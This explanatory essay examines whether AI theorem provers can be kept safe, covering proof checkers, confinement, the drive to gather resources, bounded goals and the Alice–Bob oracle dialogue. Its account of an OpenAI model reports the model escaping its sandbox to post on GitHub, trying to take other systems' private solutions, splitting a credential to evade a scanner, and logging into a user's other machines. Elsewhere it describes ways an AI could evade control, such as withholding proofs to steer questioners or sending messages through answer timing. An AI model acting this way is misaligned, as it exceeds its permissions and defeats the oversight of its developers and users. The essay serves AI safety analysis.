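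One of his biggest doubts was whether STEM AI could meet the last criterion, doing what people want from advanced AI. He thought that results in protein folding or nanotechnology might be valuable enough to make up for its narrowness, and might give its owners the time and money to make more general systems safe. But STEM AI was the only one of his eleven proposals that couldn't help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, because its safety came from knowing nothing about people. It might therefore make dangerous AI easier to build without making it safer. A prover confined to pure mathematics would know less than STEM AI, which needs some chemistry to fold proteins, so it should be safer but less useful.

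A 2023 post, *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, proposes a way to get help with alignment from such a prover anyway. The plan has four steps:

1. People type in the standard axioms of set theory and the definitions of common concepts, but no proofs. To define a gradient, for example, they must first define limits and the real numbers.
2. The model practises on random, grammatically correct statements, trying to prove or disprove each one.
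3. People add definitions that describe how computer programs behave. Whether a given program will do a given thing is now a mathematical question, which the model can try to answer.
4. People ask for short programs that solve a toy problem and about which the model can prove many short theorems. They filter out trivial results, such as anything that a copy with a tenth of the parameters could also prove, and read the rest in search of insights into how AI works.

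The post argues that asking the model the questions should be safe, because it has little information about psychology, physics or the processor it runs on, and gains nothing by working out who is asking. The programs it writes could be dangerous, since one of them might be a powerful AI. The post warns against running them with large amounts of computing power and recommends having nothing installed that could run them at all. This would rule out Lean, which can run programs, so the plan needs a checker that can confirm a theorem about a program but can't run it.

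Step 2 looks hard. Hubert and colleagues observe that self-play in a game like chess can reach every position from the starting one, but mathematics has no equivalent starting point. Random statements may be a poor substitute for the human-written problems that AlphaProof's training drew on, and according to the post, the plan probably won't work at the first attempt.

### The checker replaces trust in the prover

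Metamath, a proof assistant with an especially simple logic, has a checker of about 350 lines of Python that can verify its library of 40,000 theorems in a few seconds. A programmer could read the whole checker in an afternoon, so the case for ignoring who wrote a proof is even stronger than with Lean's kernel.

People can also use verified code without knowing anything about the motives of the AI that wrote it. This is an advantage over plans that depend on every AI being trustworthy, because many groups with different intentions release models, and others remove the safety features from commercial ones.

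An AI also has no one to persuade when a 350-line Python program checks its proofs. When people judge its work, it can do better by learning what convinces them. Ngo guessed that this was one reason Yudkowsky considered scientific research more dangerous than theorem proving, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was a factor. The most cautious user could let the checker read the proof and report only whether it is valid. If it is valid, the user learns that the theorem is true and nothing else, which leaves a deceptive AI almost no way to influence anyone. The formal-logic plan gives up this protection, because people have to read what the AI writes to learn from it.

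But a valid proof is no evidence that the AI behaved well, since the checker would accept it even if the AI had stolen computing time to find it. So the argument supports confinement only if nothing but the proof leaves the system. It also assumes that the AI can't change the statement, since the easiest way to get a proof accepted is to replace the statement with one that is easier to prove.

### A proved theorem leaves nothing more to do

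A person who asks for a proof wants one finished object. Once the kernel accepts it, V(s, p) is 1, its maximum. The shop's AI also has a definite target, but it can never be quite sure of meeting it, so even when sales are well above the target, it could try to sell more in case some customers return their purchases. A prover can recheck its proof with very little computation, and after that practically no doubt remains.

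AlphaProof's reward follows this pattern. Each tactic costs it one point, and its score for a proof is

G = −T,

where T is the number of tactics in the longest branch of the proof. The odd-square proof has a single branch of four tactics, so it scores −4. A shorter proof would score a little better, but nothing that AlphaProof does after finishing the proof can add to its score. When AlphaProof trains on variants of a hard problem, the program that assigns the work also stops sending out the problem and its variants as soon as one attempt succeeds.

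This is much less reassuring when the AI can't find a proof. The statement may be false, or too hard, and V then stays at 0 however long the AI tries. The main worry about hard proofs is that an AI that cared enough about success might look for more computing power. In Hubert and colleagues' training system, a separate program, rather than the prover, sets the budget for each attempt. It raises the budget after repeated failures, up to a fixed cap, and the attempt ends when the budget runs out.

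This argument assumes that the statement is fixed, that the AI can't move the limit, and that the AI's aim is to prove this particular theorem. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would never be finished.

### Which provers meet the assumptions

| Assumption | AlphaProof | General models that write proofs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't change the statement | Yes | Yes, if a separate program enforces it |
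| People set a limit on time or computing power | Yes | Usually |
| The AI can only propose steps in a proof | Yes, if Lean runs securely | Depends on the tools it has |
| The AI knows nothing about people, computers or physics | No | No |

The assumption that the statement stays fixed is the easiest to satisfy, though some methods are more reliable than others. *DreamProver* (2026) prompts the model not to change the theorem, which works only if the model obeys. AlphaProof's final check ran Lean on a file containing the full statement and the proof, and confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms. The instructions for the prover in *AIProver* (2026) include the warning "A file that compiles is not an answer," and the prover has an option for supplying a fixed statement.

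AlphaProof has a narrow range of actions because its network can only output tactics, which Lean runs under a time limit. A hostile tactic could still compromise the computer that runs Lean, so even this confinement depends on that computer's security.

The language model in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) has somewhat more freedom. Its prompt gives it one tool, a Lean compiler, to which it can send any code. The prover in *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) has much more freedom, because it is a general coding agent with extra tools. In *AIProver*, a general coding agent plans, judges the results and breaks up hard problems, while a model specially trained on Lean writes the proofs. Confining the Lean model would be fairly easy, but it would not confine the agent that gives it instructions.

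No prover here meets the assumption about knowledge, which is surprising in AlphaProof's case. Its developers first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public code and mathematical text, which they elsewhere call "a broad web corpus". Public code contains a great deal about computers and networks. The developers removed all Lean code from this material to keep the tests fair, not to limit the information AlphaProof learned.

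AlphaProof also relied on Gemini, which has general knowledge of the world. Besides translating the training problems, Gemini suggested 500 possible answers to each 2024 Olympiad problem that required an answer as well as a proof, and AlphaProof had to find the right one. On one problem, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong suggestions within ten minutes each. This division of labour is promising for confinement, because a general model can do the work that requires ordinary language and pass only formal statements to a prover with much less of that knowledge.

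General models learn from text about nearly everything, including how people think and how computers fail. Taking away their tools limits what they can do with this knowledge but doesn't remove it, so the argument that a prover stays inside mathematics because it knows nothing else doesn't apply to them. They are also the strongest provers. But h1's lead over AlphaProof on PutnamBench exaggerates how much a prover loses by knowing only mathematics, because the general models are newer and AlphaProof's network is small. We can't tell from that lead how good a prover trained only on mathematics would be if a developer spent as much on it.

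## The case that hard proofs still call for an AI that acts on the world

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) repeats the story from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. Nick Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, the AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computing as possible.

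The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a limit on the error of a standard formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are up to any given number. For the first trillion whole numbers, the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes and is wrong by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Nobody would object to having a proof of the hypothesis, so the trouble in the story comes entirely from the search for one.

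The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. The test looks only at the proof. V(s, p) has the same value whether the AI rented its computers or stole them.
2. Finding p takes time, computing power and knowledge.
3. More of these usually raises the chance of finding p.
4. So an AI that picks whichever plan is most likely to succeed will pick one that gets it more of these, unless something else it cares about counts against that plan.

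People who think proving is safe point out that the checker V doesn't take the state of the world as an input. But this also means V accepts a correct proof whatever damage the AI did while finding it. V therefore gives the AI no reason to avoid damage, whereas an AI that runs a shop has at least some reason to keep its customers alive, because the shop needs them.

Suppose the statement is provable and each day of searching on one computer has a 1% chance of finding a proof. After n computer-days, the chance of having found one is

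1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% for 100 computer-days and over 99% for 500. It never reaches 100%, so an AI that cares only about this number would always prefer to have another computer. Real searches are less regular, and Requena and colleagues found that simply repeating them helped only with easier problems.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument into a small mathematical model that divides the universe into regions. The agent scores each region by its state and chooses the feasible strategy with the highest total score. Its resources, which can include technology as well as energy and matter, determine what it can do in each region. For a prover, only the disk that will hold the proof affects the score. Extra resources never leave the agent with fewer options, so if it can gather resources in a region that doesn't affect its score, and recover whatever it spends there, as people do when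 they build solar panels, its score can't fall and may rise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent would trade with people only when trade gained it more than force, and that it would leave inhabited regions alone only if it cared about their state, and perhaps not even then.

They admit that their theorems aren't difficult. The more important question is whether any AI resembles their agent, which always finds and chooses the best feasible strategy. Because the strategy must be feasible, even this agent can seize only what its actions allow it to reach.

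### A goal that can be finished

An AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis could stop once it had a proof, and it would need no more resources afterwards. This seems to answer Minsky's concern that such an AI might take over vast resources to find one.

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why this is not enough. It defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible with limited effort, in a limited time and a limited part of space. Its example is the enchanted broomstick in Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which has to fill a cauldron with water. The broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. This goal is not a task in Arbital's sense, even though it has a deadline, a location and a maximum score, because the broomstick can't be completely certain that the cauldron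 is full. Its cameras or its memory might be faulty. If it maximises its expected score, it will keep adding buckets to make success very slightly more likely, until the workshop floods.

Arbital's partial remedy is for the broomstick to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. It can then fill the cauldron, be reasonably sure that it has done so, and stop. But this rule still lets it flood the workshop, because that plan also scores above 0.95. And some process inside the AI might still try to do its own part as well as possible, for example by using as little memory as it can.

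A prover that has found a proof can remove nearly all its doubt by rechecking it, which a broomstick filling a cauldron can't do. Before the prover finds a proof, most of the doubt is about whether the search will succeed. An AI that gives itself a 2% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis with its present computers has no plan for using them that reaches 95%. If it won't settle for less than 95%, it has as much reason as a maximiser to look for more computers. A threshold that keeps an AI from seeking more resources to fill a cauldron can therefore fail to do so when the task is to prove a hard theorem.

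Limiting the AI's effort is better than setting a threshold for success. Somebody could ask the AI to search for a week on a particular set of machines and report what it found. An AI that wanted only to carry out that request would gain nothing by taking more machines. But developers train provers on whether they find proofs, and nobody can yet inspect a trained network and confirm that it cares about carrying out the request rather than finding a proof.

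### Why hard theorems may need general abilities

Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* that any AI capable of hard research will be close enough to a perfect maximiser to be dangerous. Their examples of hard research include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

They call such projects "outcome-oriented", meaning that people can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. Proving an open theorem is both outcome-oriented and output-specified. Their argument runs roughly as follows. A long project runs into many obstacles that nobody foresaw. Training can't prepare a response to each one, so it favours an AI that works out a response when an obstacle appears. A good response is one that still leads to the result, so the AI has to choose its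 actions by whether they lead there. It also has to learn facts and skills that it lacked at the end of training, and the work slows down a lot if people direct all of this learning. So its abilities change after its developers have tested it. Training on behaviour also gives developers only rough control over what the AI is aiming for and which limits it respects.

Barnett and Gillen also define a goal that concerns only results. Let a be the AI's early actions, s the later state of the world, and g whether the AI achieved its goal. The goal concerns only results if

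I(a; g | s) ≈ 0,

where I measures how much a tells an observer about g when the observer already knows s. Proving meets this definition exactly. Anyone who knows which proof is in the file can work out whether it is valid, and the history of the file adds nothing.

But winning at chess also depends on reaching a certain state, and Barnett and Gillen themselves describe chess as a combination of a result, checkmate, and limits on the allowed moves. A chess program pursues checkmate relentlessly and does nothing outside the game. Proving in Lean could be the same, with the rules of logic as the allowed moves. Many of the obstacles Barnett and Gillen list, such as negotiating with a steel supplier, don't come up in mathematics. They also list the need to invent new concepts to explain results to people, which could come up in mathematics but is unnecessary if only the kernel checks the results.

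They think that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal can probably overcome the next one of the same general kind. This prediction depends on what counts as the same kind. For AlphaProof, an obstacle is a proof goal that no tactic has closed. A general coding agent also deals with missing files, failed downloads and refused permissions, and it gets better at its job by finding ways around them. It may treat a security barrier as another obstacle of this kind.

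*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a post on an online forum for AI safety, gives a reason to be less sure. It compares two players of noughts and crosses, one that looks ahead to find the best move and one that looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The first player then adapts at once, while the second keeps making its old moves and loses. The post argues that calling an AI goal-directed is a prediction about what it will do in new situations, and that people often make this prediction only because they have no better way to think about a clever machine. An intelligent agent that doesn't gather resources is possible in principle. The post accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would be dangerous, so the disagreement is about how likely such goals are. Success at proving theorems can't settle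 this, because it doesn't show what the AI would do if it ran out of computing power.

### Provers that can't act on the incentive

An incentive does no harm if the AI has no way to act on it. Suppose a prover receives a statement, proposes tactics, and stops when a separate program signals that its budget is spent. It might be the maximiser that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe, but it has no feasible way to seize a power station, so its best strategy is to use its budget well. This reply doesn't depend on the AI's goals, so it is more robust than any claim about the AI's character.

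The reply works for AlphaProof if its computer is secure, but each tool that developers give a general model adds to what it can do. An agent that runs code can try to connect to other computers. An agent that searches the web sends requests to other people's machines. These tools help with hard theorems, so developers have a reason to open a channel to the outside world, in addition to any incentive the AI has.

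An AI can get some of this help while its channel to the outside world stays narrow. In its work on Navier–Stokes, OpenAI let its agents read a stored copy of the internet, which gave them no way to post to the live one. It also let them run code, and reports that it isolated and monitored them throughout. Flaws in the software that isolates agents could weaken this protection.

### How people and AI made the great proofs of 2026

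OpenAI's researchers began the Navier–Stokes project after hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set their new model to work on all the open ones and divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that smooth motion always continues, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents settled the Euler question in about 50 hours, and people gave that result to the agents they moved to Navier–Stokes. They also gave the agents a newer version of the model partway through, and used OpenAI's coding agent to collect and share each group's best ideas. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.

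On Navier–Stokes alone, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of text. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run.

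The project fits Minsky's premises, because a great deal of computing power went into a hard theorem. But people acquired all of it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* describes how they were competing with other people. The rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved three related problems in about a month with help from an AI model. In November, the two announced a stronger solution of Navier–Stokes itself.

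Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude. The work had taken about six weeks, and he released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib said they had checked the code and were confident in the proof, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*.

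thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. He chose the direction by combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and found the right place to apply them. Claude then suggested the step that he expected to astonish other mathematicians. To control a sum of length X that tracks the primes, it proposed a chain of about √X operations called theta lifts. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that Alpöge had played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. In Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Much less is public about the computers and tools behind this proof than about OpenAI's. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The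 Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

### Did any AI try to get more than people gave it?

Anthropic had already asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis in August, which is as close as real events have come to Minsky's story. The model failed, but it increased the share of a key function's zeros known to obey the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude then volunteered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This is encouraging, because how an AI behaves when it can't find a proof is a better test than how it behaves when it can, but the evidence is a single attempt described by the company that makes the model.

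In its account of the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI doesn't mention any attempt by the agents to get more computing power or escape their isolation. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, because a company might leave such an attempt out of an announcement of a success.

OpenAI has disclosed more about another model. In May 2026, it announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described what else the model had done during limited internal use.

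In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better method. Its instructions were to post results only to an internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that isolated it, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers. In another incident, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to get their private solutions from the computers that ran the evaluation. When a scanner blocked it for using a security credential, it split the credential in two and reassembled it later. It stated in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

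OpenAI doesn't describe the task in either incident as mathematical. The first involved training a language model, and OpenAI doesn't identify the problem in the second. The model didn't seize computing power in either case, but in the second it sought other systems' answers, which would have helped it succeed. A test that checks only the answer doesn't show whether the solution was copied, just as V doesn't show how the AI obtained a proof.

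Another episode came closer to Minsky's story. OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. In one of these cases, the model noticed that a computing resource was missing and began logging in to its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to log in to colleagues' machines. OpenAI judged that the model had no good reason to do this.

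These incidents support Barnett and Gillen on one point. OpenAI says persistence explains both the model's success on hard problems and its attempts to get past barriers, and persistence would also be useful in a long search for a proof. But OpenAI found that the model was forgetting instructions during long sessions, and that training it to remember them improved its behaviour. OpenAI restored access with that training and a monitor that reviews whole sessions in place, and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. This suggests that some of the bad behaviour came from a fault that developers can fix. Separately, in July 2026, agents in an evaluation that scored only their answers acted on real computer systems outside the test.

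### How far skill at proving carries over

An AI would need more than mathematical skill to seize resources, so it matters whether the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis would extend to other tasks.

In comments that thezvi quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had most often named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expected the methods behind the proof to make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared the announcement to a private company reporting that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might be able to produce uranium that is. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he argues that the proof is harder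 than the intellectual work in nearly every other field, and that only practical matters such as specialised knowledge now stand in the way elsewhere.

Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. An AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes a similar point about physics, where experiments have to decide between equally consistent theories. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

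These views are more compatible than they look, because Yudkowsky limits his claim to things with a definite test, and neither a wedding nor a theory of gravity has a quick one. The benchmark for training small language models does have a quick test, and the model that disproved the Erdős conjecture did well on it. Several later record-setting entries cite the method it posted on GitHub. This is one small example, and since the model is general-purpose, it doesn't show that skill at mathematics caused the improvement. But breaking into a computer also has a definite test, because the login either works or fails. If Yudkowsky is right about which abilities arrive together, a prover may learn to escape its sandbox long before it learns to do things that lack a quick test, such as planning a wedding.

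## The case that an AI confined to proofs would be of little use

A sufficiently worried developer could keep tightening the restrictions on an AI until it could output almost nothing. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an imaginary conversation by Yudkowsky and others, works through an extreme case. Alice proposes restrictions, and Bob looks for ways an AI much smarter than people could get around them. They reach a design that Bob thinks might be safe, but he complains that nobody could do anything with it.

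| Alice's proposal | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | If its developers get its goals wrong, it may want to do something else |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with only a radio link | The radio signal depends on currents in its circuits, which it might learn to control |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
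| Nobody tells it about people | It may deduce a lot from its own code |
| It answers in a few bits | It can send a message through the time it takes to answer |
| People control the timing | A few bits can't be of much interest |
| It picks the better of two policies for getting the world out of danger from AI | It may pick the one that leads to a hostile AI |
| It writes proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand, and a verifier outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it | This might actually work, but it is useless |

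The theorems are in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual system of axioms for mathematics. Alice's last two designs can both produce a single bit, so Bob must care about something besides the amount of information. Nobody can check the AI's choice of policy, so an AI with its own aims can pick whichever policy serves them. The verifier in the last design calculates V(s, p), so the AI can't get a false theorem accepted.

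An AI confined to proofs can still withhold proofs it is able to find. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a post that starts from nearly the same design, calls this a potentially fatal problem. If people ask about 20 theorems, all of which the AI can prove, it can choose which ones to fail on and so produce any of 2²⁰ patterns of answers, about a million. It could use that choice to influence what people ask next and what they eventually build. People could decide in advance how each answer will affect their next question, or run several AIs and stop using any that seem to be withholding proofs. But spotting such an AI requires some idea of how hard each theorem is to prove.

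### Why Bob has no use for the box

Alice first suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. This demanding standard comes from Yudkowsky's view of the danger. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky guessed that, at best, a few groups would have dangerously powerful AI to themselves for between three months and two years. One of them would have to use it to stop everybody else from destroying the world. His usual example, which he said he did not plan to carry out, was to build tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. People in this debate call such an action a *pivotal act*. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, quotes Arbital's definition, an action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

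Alice answers that the box might take mathematics further than humans could in two hundred years. Bob isn't impressed, because he has heard many people talk as if an exciting project would save the world when it only adds a little to a common pool.

His second reason concerns research on AI safety itself. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and says its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want. By his account, they have never spent more than about a week knowing what they wanted to prove without knowing whether it was provable. If they had owned the box from the beginning, he says, their own field would be ahead by a week or a month, while some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead.

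Tiling agents, one of MIRI's research topics, suggests that much of the time goes into formulating the problem. An AI that designs its own successor needs grounds for trusting it, and the successor will need grounds for trusting the next one. Researchers would like a design that passes its aims safely through every successor. Before they can use a prover, they have to define "successor" and "trust" precisely enough for a proof, while keeping some resemblance to real machines.

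Bob's figures are a guess about one institute, though Yudkowsky knew that institute well. People who expect much more from AI mathematics agree with him about where the difficulty lies. In 2026 Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and others launched Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to automate much of the theoretical work on alignment. Its founders write that the hardest part of mathematics "may be choosing good definitions", and that AI models do not yet match the best human researchers in this kind of judgement. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion from the same year, one participant calls many of the open alignment problems either ill-defined or too hard. An example is how to reason about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, such as if 7 were even. Nothing real behaves the way such reasoning requires, so researchers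 need some philosophy before they can list the properties they want.

### Letting the AI choose the theorems

Alice then suggests that the AI could propose theorems as well as prove them, for example by showing people the form of a tiling agent. Bob finds this much more dangerous than the box.

Suppose the AI sends ten pages describing a framework for safe AI, with a valid proof that every AI built on it has some attractive property. The checker can confirm the proof, but it can't show why the AI chose this framework over others it might have described, or whether the framework has a weakness that the theorem doesn't cover. Bob's examples of such weaknesses include blackmail and "Pascal's mugging", in which an agent gives in to an absurd threat because the stakes would be enormous if the threat were real. An AI trying to gain control later could use the ten pages to recommend a framework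 with a weakness that it could exploit. It would have no room to do this if its output were a single bit about a theorem that people chose.

By 2026 researchers were already taking suggestions of this kind from unconfined AIs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to work on open problems that bear on the safety of AI. Its author said in a comment in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 further pages of problems during the writing. The author published these for anyone to work on and called the collection very much a work in progress. Another researcher, Mario Brčić, maintains an atlas of Lean-checked results relevant to AI safety, including verdicts on submitted solutions.

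Lean can check the solutions, but not whether the problems were worth solving or why a model proposed them, which is Bob's worry. However, mathematicians can read and debate these problems in public, which is safer than an isolated group building whatever its AI recommends. The collection also suggests that AI can do some of the inventing that Bob regarded as the real work, although 100 pages of problems may contain few good ones.

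### A theorem whose proof would save the world

Bob's complaint would no longer hold if somebody could name a theorem whose proof would remove the danger. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a pivotal act required only proofs, with no need to explain them to people, it would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of a, b and a + b. In that case, he would try to build a prover that relied on pattern recognition and search. But he thought helping people solve alignment was a very different task, because it would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail.

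A participant in a later online discussion asked why alignment couldn't be a theorem too. Let A be the set of available actions. A function from A to the real numbers R gives every action a score, and an optimiser is a function f that takes such a scoring and returns an action. People could then ask a prover to show that

∃ f : (A → R) → A with P(f),

where P(f) means, roughly, that f does not create other optimisers while it runs that stop it from achieving its objective. The participant hoped for a proof that would supply f itself, along with a guarantee that f has the property.

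Yudkowsky replied that if humans could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, they would be far closer to survival than they are. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, explained the difficulty by trying to state such a theorem. He considered a function that takes a description of each action's outcome and returns an action.

His first attempt was "given a true description of the world, f selects the best action". Such a function exists. Argmax tries every action and keeps the best, but it is far too slow to use. A plan of 100 yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and a computer that examined a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years.

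His second attempt was "f selects an action that scores at least 0.5, using no more than a fixed amount of computing". This f would be practical, but Soares thought it would take so long to find that somebody else would end the world first. He set this objection aside and supposed that the prover had succeeded. People would then have a machine that chose good actions when given a correct description of what each action would lead to, but somebody would still have to write that description. Nobody knows the exact laws of physics, and even if somebody did, the machine would probably need a much coarser description than one in terms of particles. Working out what follows from each action is hard, and so is judging how good the result would be. For the shop, somebody would have to work out the sales that every possible plan would bring and make sure that plans involving a fire at the rival shop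 got a low score.

Soares concluded that people who could do all this would have solved alignment already, and could describe a safe AI directly instead of asking a prover for one. He had never heard of anyone coming up with a useful sentence to prove, and nobody seemed close, though he didn't claim that none exists. Yudkowsky made a similar point about a proof that an AI would put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. He wrote that anyone who could state that theorem would have done "250% of the work" of aligning an AI.

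Most of Soares's difficulties don't apply to the participant's original question, because P(f) is a claim about how an optimiser behaves and doesn't involve strawberries or shops. The participant pointed out that a proof might let people build an AI that reliably pursued the aim they gave it, even if it destroyed the world on the way. That would be progress, because nobody knew how to do even that. But as Bob also pointed out, a prover can't start until somebody supplies a precise definition, in this case of an optimiser, and the participant admitted to not really understanding what optimisation is.

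### Asking for designs instead of verdicts

People can ask a prover to find things, whereas Bob treats the box only as a way of confirming theorems they already have in mind. *A list of things I might do with a proof oracle* gives twenty uses to refute the claim that mathematical provers would not help with alignment at all. The imagined oracle accepts a problem stated about as precisely as an Olympiad question, formalises it, proves the answer and writes a readable summary. Many of the uses depend on questions of the form "find X such that X has property Y". X might be an encryption scheme that quantum computers can't break, the best chip for reaching a given accuracy at predicting text, or an image generator that never reproduces a picture from its training data.

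Even Alice's one-bit box can answer such questions. Suppose somebody wants a factor of 91, other than 1, that fits in four binary digits. There are two, 7 (0111) and 13 (1101). The person asks for a proof that some such factor begins with 0, then for a proof that one begins with 01, then 011, and then 0111. After four proofs, the person knows that 7 is a factor. A design a million binary digits long would need about a million questions.

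The AI could cheat by withholding a proof. If it failed to prove that a factor begins with 0, and the person took this for a no, they would next ask about factors that begin with 1, and the search would end at 13 instead of 7. That difference is harmless, but in a search for a computer program, the AI could lead people to the program it preferred. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* proposes asking for the first solution in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, and demanding a proof of every no as well as every yes. The AI can then only give the one possible answer or fail.

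Proving that the answer is no can take a lot of work, because the proof has to rule out every candidate. The same post therefore uses *interactive proofs*, in which the verifier sends the AI a series of questions that depend on random numbers the AI can't see. Computer scientists have shown that a fairly weak verifier can use this method to check answers to any problem a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took, with a tiny chance of error. It is unclear how much extra work this would be for the AI.

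The author thinks an AI confined to proofs could clearly be used to build software and hardware to a specification, find security flaws and break codes. These uses would bring its owners money and power but would probably not be pivotal, and news of them might attract more investment into making AI more capable. Designs for molecular machines would be pivotal, but it is unclear whether anyone could write the specification. The author says the main obstacle is that the questions people care about lack mathematical definitions.

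Critics of the list of twenty uses also objected that a theorem prover normally receives a problem somebody has already formalised, while the imagined oracle has to formalise it too. One critic thought that formalising some entries would itself require a strongly superhuman general intelligence. The list also proposes defining an AI as aligned if a simulation of all living humans, with unlimited time to study the world the AI created, would agree that it is aligned. A commenter objected that humans have finite memories, so unlimited time would not let them understand everything, and that people whose minds had grown enough to do so might no longer share our values.

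Some properties are easy to state precisely but are not what anyone wants. One example is a request for the trading algorithm with the highest returns on past financial data. The winner could have a record of past prices built in and buy each share just before it rose, which would not help with future trades.

The list's author replied that it was never meant to be practical, and that perhaps two or three of the uses would work with systems built before a "singularity", when AI advances beyond human control or understanding. An unsympathetic commenter accepted only one, a provably helpful, harmless and honest chatbot, and warned that the available definitions of those words would not be as good as one would like. Two or three uses would refute the claim that provers would be no help, but nobody offered a theorem that would meet Bob's standard.

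### Theorems as a defence against AI

*Provably safe systems* (2023) is much more hopeful. It presents mathematical proof as humanity's most powerful means of controlling a hostile AI, because even the cleverest AI can't prove a false theorem. Under its plan, machines would require proofs before they acted. Chips in data centres would run only programs that came with a certificate of safety, and machines that make DNA would not start without a proof that the result was harmless. The plan would need a prover, which gives the box a use that Bob overlooked, but it would also need a precise definition of "harmless" and theorems about the physical world.

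Other defenders of theorems would settle for one of the form "if X is true, this AI is safe", which is valuable whenever people are more confident of X than they were of the AI's safety. One person in an online debate would have been comfortable switching on an AI that was safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture was true. The conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, had no proof, but almost every mathematician believed it. This example supports Bob's argument, since using an AI to prove the conjecture would add only a little confidence. The difficult and valuable step is connecting the AI's safety to the conjecture.

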